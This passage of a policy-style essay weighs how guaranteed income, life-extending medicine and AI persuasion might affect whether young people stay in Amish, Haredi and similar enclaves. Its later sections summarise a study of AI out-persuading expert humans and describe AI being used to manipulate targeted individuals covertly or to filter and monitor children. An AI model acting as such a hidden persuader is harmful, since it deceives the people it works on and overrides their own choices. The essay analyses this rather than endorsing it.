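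The historian James Axtell gathered accounts of colonists who were captured by Native Americans and chose to stay in *The White Indians of Colonial America* (1975). Native families adopted many captives, often in place of relatives who had died, and treated them as full kin. Axtell argued that captives stayed for the affection and sense of community they found, and for a freer life with fewer worries. In 1764 a British army officer, Henry Bouquet, forced Ohio villages to surrender more than 200 captives. The villagers had to tie up some of the captives to hand them over, and several women later ran back.

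These cases show that people sometimes reject a richer society even when they know what it offers. But Alden Vaughan and Daniel Richter, who later counted New England's captives, found that only a small minority joined Native communities for good. Most of those who did had been taken as children and had grown up with a new family. They were also turning down life on an eighteenth-century farm, with its long hours and debts. An AI society might offer wealth without the labour that Franklin thought had driven them away.

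### An income without work

An AI society might pay everyone an income whether or not they worked. No community in the historical cases faced such an offer, so its effects can only be inferred.

A guaranteed income would pay a buggy maker as much as an engineer, so it would largely remove the penalty that Amish leavers and former Haredi men now face for their limited schooling. The enclave's poorest members would then gain the most from leaving, relative to what they had, and would feel the strongest pull, as in Lancaster, whereas in the kibbutzim the pull was strongest on the most able. The enclave might keep its best farmers and teachers. The kibbutzim kept their skilled workers by changing how they shared out earnings, but the enclave could not keep its other members that way, because its whole income might be smaller than what the AI society gave away.

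Paying leavers from their first day outside would also matter, because they now struggle most in their early years. With that income, someone could leave after a quarrel and rent a room the next day. More people might return, too, since they would lose so little by trying life outside.

Married couples might be affected most. Today a couple with six children who leave the Amish must support eight people on one or two low wages. If the AI society paid children as well as adults, the same family would receive eight incomes. Leaving after baptism, now uncommon, could then become common, and couples who left would take the community's future members with them. They would still face shunning and the loss of relatives.

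Suppose instead that the AI society paid everyone 200 units a year, wherever they lived. An enclave member who also produced 60 units of food and goods would lose the 60 by leaving, rather than gain 140 as they would if only outsiders were paid. Equal payment would therefore remove most of the financial reason to go, but not all of it, because the enclave's rules would limit what members could buy, and the same 200 would buy far more outside.

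Equal payment could also weaken the enclave from within, because members with money of their own would need less of the mutual aid that now ties them together. Pooling the payments in a fund, as a kibbutz holds its property in common, would restore that dependence. But anyone who left after ten years would then give up a share worth up to ten years' income, so staying would be weaker evidence of consent.

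Some enclaves might refuse the money, as the Amish gave up Social Security benefits. Refusing would protect mutual aid but would not narrow the income gap. It is unknown whether accepting or refusing would keep more of the young, since the Amish refused a pension that comes late in life, not an income large enough to live on at 18.

### If the outside stops buying

The Amish need income from outside customers to pay for land, taxes and hospital bills. If AI systems could make furniture and grow food for almost nothing, an enclave might have little to sell. Some buyers would probably still pay for things made by human hands, and visitors might pay to see the place. But that market could be small, and an enclave that lived by it would depend on outsiders' tastes.

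Without outside income, the enclave would have to live off its land. It could probably keep the land it already owned if the AI society did not tax it heavily, but richer outsiders could outbid it for any additional land.

Losing outside customers and employers might help a community keep its young, because young people who never worked outside would make fewer friends there. We can only guess whether this would outweigh the effect of poverty. Young people left St Kilda after contact with outsiders had increased and the market for the islanders' goods had declined, so we can't tell from its history how much each change contributed.

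## When the outside society lives much longer

People who left an enclave for an AI society might gain decades of life as well as a higher income. Today's enclaves give little evidence of how the young would respond, because the Amish, the best-studied of them, live about as long as their neighbours or longer.

### Amish health and Amish medicine

Cory Anderson told Penn State that Amish life expectancy averages 81.2 years, a few years above the American average. His study used directory records of about 263,000 people, but he did not explain in the interview how he calculated the figure. The directories miss about a tenth of the Amish, including, according to Stone and colleagues, many of the strictest groups. Even if people in that tenth died five years younger, the overall average would fall by only half a year.

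*Living the Good Life?* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2012) compared 2,108 Lancaster County Amish born between 1890 and 1921 with 5,079 white participants of about the same age in the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running study of heart disease in Massachusetts. For 97 percent of the Amish, the researchers found a date of death or confirmed that they were still alive. Amish men lived three years longer on average than the Framingham men, and women in the two groups lived equally long. The comparison leaves out deaths before 30. The researchers suspect that less smoking, more physical activity and close communities helped the Amish, but they did not test this.

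The Amish achieved this with much less hospital care. From 2002 to 2004, Lancaster hospitals discharged Amish men aged 25 and over after treatment for heart and circulatory disease at a yearly rate of 37 per 10,000, compared with 273 per 10,000 among white American men. The gap is partly because the Amish are younger, but a large gap remained after the researchers adjusted for age. The researchers may have missed some Amish patients, because the hospitals identified them only by stated religion or membership of the Amish Aid health plan. They also could not tell whether the Amish needed less care or would have lived even longer with more of it.

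A settlement's average lifespan can also hide wide differences among its members. Atlas Obscura's *The Indiana Amish Are Blessed With a Genetic Fountain of Youth* reports that in Berne, Indiana, carriers of a rare gene variant lived to 85 on average, while other members of the community lived to 71.

The Amish refuse very little medicine outright. They have no doctors of their own because they end schooling early, but *Health Needs Assessment of Five Pennsylvania Plain Populations* reports that they and similar groups use outside doctors and modern treatments. They stay out of Medicare and Medicaid, the government health programmes, and generally pay for care as a community. Mitchell and colleagues attribute their low use of hospitals mainly to custom about when to seek care, which they trace partly to the community's refusal of health insurance. They give the difficulty of travelling without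 cars as a secondary reason. Stone and colleagues add that the Amish make limited use of contraception and apparently have few or no abortions. Counties with Amish populations tend to have lower COVID-19 vaccination rates, but a Penn State article rejects the claim, popular online, that the Amish did not vaccinate at all.

A young Amish person therefore gives up income and schooling by staying, but probably no years of life.

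### How much longer, and from what age

Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, guesses in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years, and that this might double the human lifespan to about 150. He points out that life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to about 75, and that some drugs already extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 percent. The first argument is weak, as he partly concedes, because most of that gain came from preventing early deaths, especially in childhood, rather than slowing ageing. A lifespan of 150 is therefore an assumption here, chosen to make the effects on an enclave easy to see.

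Those effects depend on whether a treatment slows ageing or reverses it. Suppose it halves the speed of ageing from the day a person starts, and that without it everyone dies at 81. For someone who starts at 20, the remaining 61 years become 122, so they die at 142. Someone who starts at 50 dies at 112, and someone who starts at 70 dies at 92. Each year of delay shortens life by a year, so the pressure to leave would be greatest in early adulthood, when the Amish decide about baptism.

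If the treatment could restore an old body, people could spend 70 years in the enclave and then leave without losing anything by waiting. The enclave would keep more of its young people but might lose most of its old people. Amodei forecasts both kinds of medicine. For example, he expects researchers to find ways to prevent Alzheimer's but thinks existing damage may be very hard to reverse.

### A sick child

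Some parents would have to choose whether to leave long before they thought about their own old age. If an enclave banned AI medicine, and one child in fifty got an illness that only AI medicine could cure, a couple with six children would have an 11 percent chance (1 − 0.98^6) that at least one fell ill. If every couple with a sick child left to get the cure and took their healthy children with them, the enclave could lose one child in nine.

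Inherited disorders would affect fewer couples, because they recur within families. If the same one child in fifty had a disorder that requires a faulty gene from both parents, about 7 percent of couples would have a sick child. But the Amish and related groups descend from small numbers of founding families and have high rates of some of these disorders. Amodei expects AI to prevent most genetic disease by screening embryos, and perhaps to cure it in living people through safer gene editing. Parents who reject abortion might also reject embryo screening but still want the cure for a child already born.

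The enclave could avoid nearly all of this loss by letting families go out for treatment and come home, as the Amish do now.

### When courts decide for the child

Some parents would refuse the cure, and a court might then overrule them. The American law on this goes back to *Prince v. Massachusetts* (1944), a child labour case. Sarah Prince, a Jehovah's Witness, had taken her nine-year-old niece, whose guardian she was, to offer religious magazines on the street in the evening. The Supreme Court upheld her conviction, reasoning that parents may make martyrs of themselves but not of children too young to choose. It added that religious freedom does not include a right to expose a child to ill health or death, and courts have since relied on that principle to order medical treatment. The *Yoder* ruling, which let Amish children leave school early, kept this limit, because the majority stressed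 that nobody had shown any harm to the children's health.

An Ohio case tested the principle on an Amish family in 2013. The parents of a 10-year-old girl with lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system, stopped her chemotherapy because it made her so ill, and chose natural remedies instead. Her doctors put her chance of survival with chemotherapy at about 85 percent and expected her to die without it. Akron Children's Hospital asked a court to appoint a guardian who could consent to treatment. A county judge refused, but an appeals court sided with the hospital. The family left home before the guardian could act, and the guardian eventually gave up. The family's lawyer said that the girl appeared healthy. Because she had received some chemotherapy, and hers is only one case, her recovery is weak evidence of whether her parents judged the risk correctly.

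Courts also weigh how well a treatment works and what it puts the child through. In *Newmark v. Williams* (1991), Delaware's Supreme Court refused to order chemotherapy for a three-year-old whose parents were Christian Scientists, because the treatment was harsh and had only a 40 percent chance of success. Better medicine would therefore weaken the parents' position. If an AI society could cure the same cancer with pills that almost always worked, few judges following these cases would let parents refuse.

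These cases apply less clearly to ageing, which puts no child in immediate danger. If people could start treatment at 18 with little loss, children whose parents refused it would lose almost nothing, because they could choose it as adults. But if treatment had to begin in childhood, a child whose parents refused might lose decades of life, and a judge could reason from *Prince* that parents may give up their own extra years but not their child's. No court has faced this question, and an AI society might have different laws.

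Compulsory treatment could even help an enclave keep its young, because they would reach adulthood with long lives ahead of them and have no need to leave for treatment. But some parents would probably move away before their children could be treated, as the Ohio family did.

### Leaving at any age

At present most Amish people who leave do so as young adults, so one retention rate describes the community fairly well. That would change if people had a strong reason to leave at 40 or 70. Let h be the chance that a member leaves in any one year. If h stays constant, the share of a group still inside after t years, ignoring deaths, is

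share still inside = e^(−ht)

At 1 percent a year, 61 percent remain after 50 years. Half have left after 69.

| Yearly chance of leaving | Still inside after 50 years | Still inside after 130 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% | 88% |
| 0.5% | 78% | 52% |
| 1% | 61% | 27% |
| 2% | 37% | 7% |

The last column covers adult life from 20 to 150, so it applies only to an enclave that accepted the medicine. Members of such an enclave would have less reason to leave, but many more years in which they could leave.

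A departure rate of 1 percent a year is well above the present Amish rate after baptism, but other communities have lost members faster. Kibbutz members in Abramitzky's census study left at about 2 percent a year.

Members probably wouldn't leave at a constant rate, because longer life would appeal most to people who feel their age or have just been diagnosed with a serious illness. If 0.2 percent left each year from age 20 to 50 and 5 percent each year after that, about 94 percent would still be inside at 50, but only 21 percent of those who live to 80 would still be inside at that age. The enclave would lose most of its old people but almost none of its parents of young children.

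Such losses would make the community smaller at any given time but would not slow its growth, because the leavers would already have raised the next generation. *Biocultural Approaches to Health and Mortality in an Old Order Amish Community* describes a conservative settlement where only 3 percent of people were over 60, compared with 18 percent in the surrounding countryside, largely because births were so high. A settlement can evidently manage with few old people. But old parents there were usually still around for their own children, whereas in the example most would have left.

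The age at which couples leave matters more than how many do, because young children go with them. Suppose a woman has six children, born when she is 22, 25, 28, 31, 34 and 37. The table shows what happens if a third of couples leave at a given age and take every child under 18, while 85 percent of the other children stay.

| Mother's age when the couple leaves | Children lost per couple that leaves | Factor per generation |
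|---|---|---|
| 35 | 6 (the last born outside) | 1.70 |
| 45 | 4 | 1.98 |
| 55 | 0 | 2.55 |

In this example, leaving at 55 does not reduce growth, while leaving at 35 cuts the growth factor by a third. An enclave with families of six would still grow after that loss. If women had three children each and a third of couples left with all their children, the factor would fall from 1.28 to 0.85 and the enclave would shrink. If the new medicine also let women have children later in life, couples would still have young children at home at older ages, so late departures would reduce growth more.

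Grown children might also follow their parents out. In Geauga, people whose older sibling had left were much more likely to leave. Nobody seems to have measured the effect of a parent's departure, but parents thriving outside at 100 could keep inviting their children to join them.

### Relatives who outlive the enclave

If the people outside were the only ones with the medicine, a woman who left at 20 could outlive the sister who stayed by some 70 years. She would also outlive her sister's children and probably her sister's grandchildren, and she would know that the medicine might have saved them.

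People in the enclave would gradually come to have many living relatives outside it. Suppose that couples have six children, 15 percent of each generation leaves, generations are 30 years apart, and leavers live to 150. A 20-year-old in the enclave would have 5 siblings, 10 aunts and uncles by blood, 20 siblings of grandparents and 40 siblings of great-grandparents. About 11 of these 75 people would have left, and all 11 could still be alive, the oldest aged around 110. With lifespans like today's, only two to five of them would be alive. Marriages between cousins, which are common in small communities, would lower both numbers.

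The effect on retention would depend on how much contact members had with people who had left. An enclave that strictly shunned leavers might hardly notice them, though it would have to keep up the shunning for more than a century. Where families stayed in touch, as many in Lancaster did, each young person would know several people who had left long ago and were still healthy, which might make leaving seem safer than any argument could. Young people would also give up more by staying than their ancestors had.

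Religious belief might make a shorter life easier to accept. People who expect to meet their relatives again after death, and who fear for their souls if they leave, may not think 70 extra years on earth are worth the risk. Secular objectors to AI would not have these beliefs, so their children would probably find the longer life harder to refuse.

### Amodei's worry about people who opt out

Amodei fears an "opt-out problem", in which the people least able to make good decisions refuse the technologies that would improve their decisions, fall further and further behind, and perhaps become a "dystopian underclass". He does not think it ethical to coerce them, and suggests improving public understanding of science, perhaps with AI's help. He expects the problem to fade, because movements against technology have historically been "more bark than bite". He argues that most people eventually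 adopt new health and consumer products when they can choose as individuals, and that the technologies that stall, such as nuclear power, tend to depend on collective political decisions.

His distinction gives a reason to doubt that an enclave's refusal would fade. An Amish congregation decides together about cars and grid electricity, and members who break the Ordnung answer to the church. The Amish have kept refusing these things while their numbers grew rapidly. But their use of medicine supports him, because communities that refuse cars still go to hospitals. Medicine may be the hardest benefit for any community to refuse, since refusing it harms particular people whom everyone knows.

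The feedback loop Amodei fears could arise in an enclave even if no one there was a poor decision-maker. If the AI society had drugs that sharpened thinking, children raised without them would be at a growing disadvantage in judging whether to stay. Their parents would have opted out for them, and Amodei's objection to coercing people gives no clear guidance on that. It protects the parents' choice, but a child could die of a curable disease at 12, before being old enough to choose.

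### Taking the medicine and refusing the rest

An enclave could escape most of these losses by accepting the AI society's medicine and nothing else. The Amish and Haredim already accept ordinary medicine while refusing much else, and few people would say that hospitals have made them less Amish or Haredi. The medicine itself would probably change little for groups like these, whose most important refusals concern other things. But living to 150 might affect them a good deal, since the young would take over farms much later and elders could keep control for a century.

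Whether people who had withdrawn to avoid AI could accept the outside society's medicine depends on what they objected to. If they did not want AI systems making decisions about their lives, they could perhaps accept a drug that AI had discovered, as long as a human nurse from the enclave gave it. Some Amish groups draw a similar line when they allow milk-cooling tanks powered by batteries but not by the grid. An enclave that let an AI system monitor its members from birth and decide their treatment would have accepted the equivalent of the grid connection, and it would be hard to call it the same community.

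That line might be difficult to hold. The Amish depend on outside doctors because they limit schooling, but an enclave could train its own. Those doctors might still be unable to understand treatments designed by AI systems, and would then have to follow the systems' instructions. The boundary of medicine is also unclear. Amodei's list of likely advances includes cures for depression and drugs that would help anyone concentrate or feel better day to day. An enclave would have to rule on each one, as Amish congregations have done with farm equipment, and parents of sick children would press for more exceptions.

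An enclave would also have to pay for the medicine. If it had little to sell, it could keep its members alive only as long as the AI society gave the medicine away.

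## AI that draws the young out and AI that keeps them in

Higher incomes and longer lives would draw some young people out of an enclave even if nobody outside tried to attract them. AI outside the enclave could add to that pull by producing entertainment, companionship and arguments tailored to a particular teenager. Parents inside could use AI to teach and monitor the same teenager and to filter what the teenager sees.

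### How well AI persuades

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), first released as a preprint in June 2026, compares AI with skilled human persuaders. Its four experiments include 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people they tried to persuade. In three of the experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A program chose at random whether the partner was a person or an AI model, without telling the participant which. From the change in ratings, the researchers subtracted the change they found after a chat about a neutral topic.

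| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The 56 debaters, four of them world champions, chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. As coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place, but they still lost. The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held it to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion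 better than the number of accurate ones.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity.

AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, a median of ten months after the policy conversations in the first two experiments and five months after those in the third. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months after the first.

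### From an opinion to a departure

These participants changed their minds about a policy or gave away part of a small sum they had just received, but someone who leaves an enclave gives up daily life with their family. David and Keller likened leaving Haredi society to migration, and few people emigrate because of one good argument. According to Out for Change, former Haredim mostly leave for a different way of life, so arguments about whether the faith is true would also fail to address many leavers' reasons.

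The enclave's own persuaders also have advantages that the experiments did not test. Hackenburg and colleagues note that their persuaders were strangers to the listeners, and that AI's lead may not hold over people the listener already knows and trusts. They add that how often people encounter a message can matter more than how persuasive it is. Parents and teachers have 18 years of daily contact, while an outside persuader might have a few conversations.

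An AI society could change that balance if the young talked to AI every day. Nobody knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up, and Hackenburg and colleagues name this as a question for further research. If each conversation renewed the last one's effect before it faded, the fall to 1.9 points would do little to reassure parents.

AI companions could have more influence than AI persuaders on whether the young leave. An always-available companion might introduce them to other ways of thinking and help them cope after leaving, as non-Amish co-workers did for Faulkner's interviewees. It could also answer practical questions about housing, schooling and money. But a lonely member who could confide in a companion might feel less need to leave. It is unclear which effect would be larger.

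### The case that AI will seal communities off

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argues that AI may let closed communities last for centuries. He expects the outside world to become much more frightening to parents, as AI produces media that captures attention better than anything today and speeds up cultural change. Cheap AI labour would also make it worthwhile to manipulate ordinary people as carefully as swindlers now target the very rich. A stranger who flirted with someone's daughter might be following a plan that an AI system had spent the equivalent of years preparing.

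Parents would then have better reasons to isolate their children, and would find it easier to do. They now have to check books and websites, find teaching materials and accept that their side's novels and films are often worse. AI could write thousands of good novels that shared the parents' values, teach advanced mathematics without mentioning evolution, and read every message a child sent. Children from closed communities often struggle to earn a living outside because they lack qualifications and contacts, but that would matter little if nobody had to work. If people also stopped dying of old age, the church elders of 2025 could still be making the rules in 3025. Shlegeris thinks many believers would use these tools because they would rather keep a belief central to their identity than the principle of following the evidence.

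To reach this conclusion, he assumes that AI systems do not seize power, that no company head or president uses them to do so, and that governments share out enough of the wealth for people to live without working. He also assumes that governments keep roughly today's norms, neither forcing AI systems to expose people to other views nor allowing completely sealed communities. He is not confident in the forecast and offers it as a possibility worth exploring.

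Even on those assumptions, if nobody needed a job, parents would lose less by isolating their children, but the children would also lose less by leaving.

The step about elders depends on birth rates and on who votes. According to Nolt in *You hold the whole world in your hand*, every baptised man and woman in an Amish church has an equal vote, though a bishop can delay a question or ignore a gradual change. If nobody died, women had six children and 85 percent of the young stayed, the founders would be about 0.6 percent of the community after five generations. If each generation were only as large as the last, they would be one in six. Founders could rule for a thousand years only if their offices lasted for life or their votes counted for more. Long lives would give them time to write such rules, but would not stop new voters from joining.

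Shlegeris's congregations also keep their faith by using AI at every stage. In one of his examples, a pastor asks an AI system what will happen to his church, and the system predicts that the congregation will become more faithful if it uses AI deliberately to protect its beliefs, and will lose its religion if it does not. If that were generally true, a community that refused AI would be the least able to protect itself.

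### Phones, filters and the Haredim

The internet is the closest precedent for how AI might affect young people in these communities. It gave young people in strict communities private access to the outside world, and the communities responded with filters and monitoring.

The share of Haredim using the internet rose quickly, from 39 percent in 2014 to 68 percent in 2024. *State of Haredi Society Annual Report 2025* (Regev and Miletzky, 2026) gives these figures, and the second is close to the Israel Democracy Institute's 69 percent. But Haredim went online cautiously. Only 53 percent of families had a connection at home, and 39 percent of Haredim used WhatsApp, compared with 91 percent of other Jews. Most used computers in places where others could see the screen, or went online at work or in supervised internet rooms. Many schools require parents to declare that they have no computer at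 home. Since 64 percent of families own one, some parents may be signing false declarations.

Phones are harder to monitor, so the rabbis were stricter about them. According to Firstpost, a rabbinical committee and Israel's three main mobile operators created the "kosher" phone, which blocks messaging, video, radio and the internet. Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS, 2022) cited official figures that 70 percent of Haredim had no phone with internet access, and a research company's estimate that filters covered about 78 percent of home connections.

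Many users seem to want the filters. Internet Society's *Internet and The Ultra-Orthodox Community In Israel* (2022) reports that the vast majority of people with a filtered connection did not want to unblock anything, and that over 80 percent of those surveyed worried about becoming addicted to the internet. But people who wanted an open connection had probably already found one. Religion Watch's *“Double-lifers” influencing ultra-Orthodox communities* reports that it is not uncommon for young people to have two smartphones, one filtered and one not. It also describes dissidents who find one another online and remain in the community, so they count as retained even though they have given up part of its way of life.

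Defection did rise over the same years, and Tablet names the internet and smartphones, alongside poverty, as an important reason. The timing only partly supports this. The rise began with people born in the early 1980s, most of whom had made their choice to stay or leave before 2010, when about three in ten Haredim were online. In the Out for Change figures, defection then rises by 1.0 to 1.4 percentage points with each later five-year group. Internet use rose from about 43 percent in 2016–17 to 68 percent in 2021–22, according to Cahaner and Malach. But defection among people who turned 20 in those years was only 1.2 points higher than in the previous group, though a few of them may still leave.

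Comparing the streams weakens the case further. In a 2021 survey reported by Israel National News, the Lithuanian stream used the internet more than Hasidim or Sephardim did. Yet the share leaving the Lithuanian stream stayed level among people born from the mid-1980s to the mid-1990s, while it rose in the other two. Sephardim, who leave at the highest rate, were the most likely to go online by phone. Private access may therefore matter more than access in general, but many Sephardim who left were children of people who had joined the community as adults, and that probably matters more than private access.

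The direction of cause is also uncertain. The Jerusalem Post's *What effects does first exposure to social media have* describes a study of people who first used social media after leaving their communities, so it cannot have drawn them out. Official figures are incomplete because the survey question has excluded smartphone browsing since 2023. Even if the internet had caused the whole rise of about five points in defection since the 1970s cohorts, the Haredim would still be keeping about 87 percent of their children.

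### Amish phones and Hutterite screens

Some Amish builders began using mobile phones in the early 1990s because new housing estates had no landlines yet. Nolt writes that the argument over phones changed once they could reach the internet, which the Amish had long rejected. In 2014, parents in Lancaster County asked an Amish businessman to warn their teenagers about the danger. Many of the teenagers and a good number of the parents already had phones. The businessman said that people cannot make consistently good choices alone, and that a phone hides their choices from the church.

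Some congregations had members replace their mobile phones with a box that connects an ordinary handset to the mobile network but cannot send texts or open a website. The box is also too big to hide easily. The MIT Press Reader's *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over* describes a similar box in a settlement that sent out about 100 building crews each day. Several ministers there feared that private texting could lead to affairs. Anabaptist World's *Tech-savvy Amish* describes an unspoken deal elsewhere, in which ministers preach against phones and computers but rarely stop business owners from using them.

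So far there is no sign that phones have emptied Amish churches. Religion Watch's *Amish, Hasidic Jews wrestle with taming or disdaining Internet* (2017) reports growth of 150 percent in 25 years while the devices spread. But growth is a poor measure of how many children stay, because with six children per woman, a fall in retention from 85 to 75 percent would lengthen the doubling time only from 22 to about 26 years. The strictest groups, some of which will not even speak into a telephone, lose the fewest children, but the Ohio figures that show this date from 2005, so the gap is older than the smartphone.

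A better test would follow the young people of Shipshewana, Indiana, where Nolt says mobile phones had been fairly common for at least a decade by 2015, and compare them with those of a settlement that refused phones. Hutterite colonies could also be compared, since they differ on phones and the internet. Nolt doubts that Hutterite retention is still falling, but he was not discussing phones.

The internet tested the Haredim and Amish less than AI would. Most of what they found online was made for other people, while an AI could address them by name, respond to their doubts and take their families into account.

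### Guarding against AI without using it

In January 2026, rabbis in Lakewood, New Jersey, learned that people could reach AI services by dialling an ordinary phone number. Israel National News' *Rabbis in Lakewood warn of AI addiction* explains that a rabbis' committee in Israel blocks such numbers, but the United States has no equivalent. The rabbis called a fast day. They also agreed to promote phones and lines that block AI, according to Lakewood Alerts' *Gedolei Yisroel Convene in Lakewood for Emergency Gathering to Address AI Dangers*. By February, Let's Talk Tech's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a guide for Haredi teachers, linked to a list of these phones and lines.

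The Gur Hasidim banned all conversation with AI, even for work, but Israel National News' *Gur Hasidim prohibit use of artificial intelligence* reports that they allow supervised use of some tools that only produce an output, such as an image. The Skverer Hasidim had already banned AI altogether, according to The Forward's *There is no Hasidic ban on tech*. In May the head of the Satmar Hasidim said that families could once keep a dangerous device out of the house but that this no longer worked. He also told his followers to report anyone with a connection to AI, according to Israel National News' *Satmar Rebbe warns*.

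Byron (2026), in *The Jewish Case Against AI*, writes that the rabbis behind the Lakewood meeting fear pornography and heresy but also object that studying the Torah requires toil, which a machine cannot do for anyone. She adds that other Haredi groups mocked the attempted ban. The journalist Louis Keene, who covered the meeting in *These rabbis are making a case against AI. Will anyone listen?*, told her that a rule matters little if nobody follows it. Spiriton (2026), in *The Haredim’s New, Liberal Friend*, writes that AI is already entering Haredi society in Israel and that the rabbis consider their campaign weak and late.

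These communities are fighting AI with lists of blocked numbers, approved handsets and informers. Such methods work when someone can write down what to block. They would work much less well against AI systems that could speak through any device, change their approach daily and sound like a friend. Detecting those systems might require another AI system to listen to every call, in which case an enclave that objected to AI would have to use it to keep its children away from such systems.

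An enclave might hire an outside company to filter its telephone lines with AI instead of owning the AI itself. Many Amish congregations make a similar distinction with cars. They let members ride in a car that a neighbour drives but not own one, because owning it would make them too independent. But an Amish passenger still chooses where to go, whereas the company would decide whom the enclave's members could hear, and the enclave would have no means of checking its decisions.

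Bringing AI inside would solve that problem but defeat the enclave's purpose. Children who had learned to read with a patient AI tutor would have little reason to share their parents' fear of AI. The rule of the Gur Hasidim suggests a compromise, an AI filter that blocks content but never talks with the children. It would leave their lessons and friendships to people but still let AI control what they could hear.

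The remaining option is to own no device that AI could speak through. The Swartzentrubers in upstate New York, who ask neighbours to make calls for them, come close to this. Children without phones would need no filter, so the dilemma would hardly arise at home. But it would return whenever young people worked outside the community, where AI might be in every shop and vehicle, or when visitors came in. The community would therefore also have to limit contact with outsiders, which would be harder if it made its living by selling to them.

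### What the AI society allows

An enclave of a few thousand people could not set the rules for how AI is used to persuade its young. If the AI society let anyone aim AI persuaders at them, churches, companies and former members could all try to recruit them. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the firms that build and control AI could also favor one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for. The same firms could refuse to help an enclave make its own case.

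A ban on persuasion would have to distinguish persuading from answering. If a 17-year-old asked an AI system what life was like outside, an honest description of the income and medicine available might be the most persuasive thing it could say. A narrower rule could stop AI systems from starting conversations with the enclave's children but still let them answer adults who asked. Another rule could hold AI to human length and speed, which removed its lead over the best debaters in the experiments. AI would then still be as persuasive as those debaters, who moved opinion by almost 10 points. Earlier research found that labelling messages as AI-written did not make them less persuasive.

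If parents could read every message their children sent, the enclave might keep more of them, but their staying would be weak evidence that they wanted to. Forbidding all monitoring, though, would rule out even the filters that many Haredim seem to want. INSS's *Haredi Society and the Internet* describes a smaller dispute of this kind in Israel, over a minister's plan to abolish the dialling codes that identify kosher phones. The codes let a community see from someone's number whether they are following the rule to use such a phone. Most Haredi groups joined protests against the plan.

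A compromise could allow filters for children, let adults remove their own, and guarantee everyone a way to contact outsiders that no filter could block. If most adults kept their filters, as the Internet Society survey suggests they might, the enclave would lose little and could fairly claim their consent. But by then parents might have used AI to shape their children so thoroughly that few would ever use that guarantee. Shlegeris's forecast therefore depends heavily on his assumption about government. It would be less likely to come true if the law guaranteed every child some unfiltered contact with outsiders, and more likely if the law let parents seal their children off completely.

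An enclave that refused AI would also struggle to tell whether the AI society was keeping its promises. A persuader could work through a customer, a pen friend or a young man at a market stall, who would look to the enclave like any other outsider.
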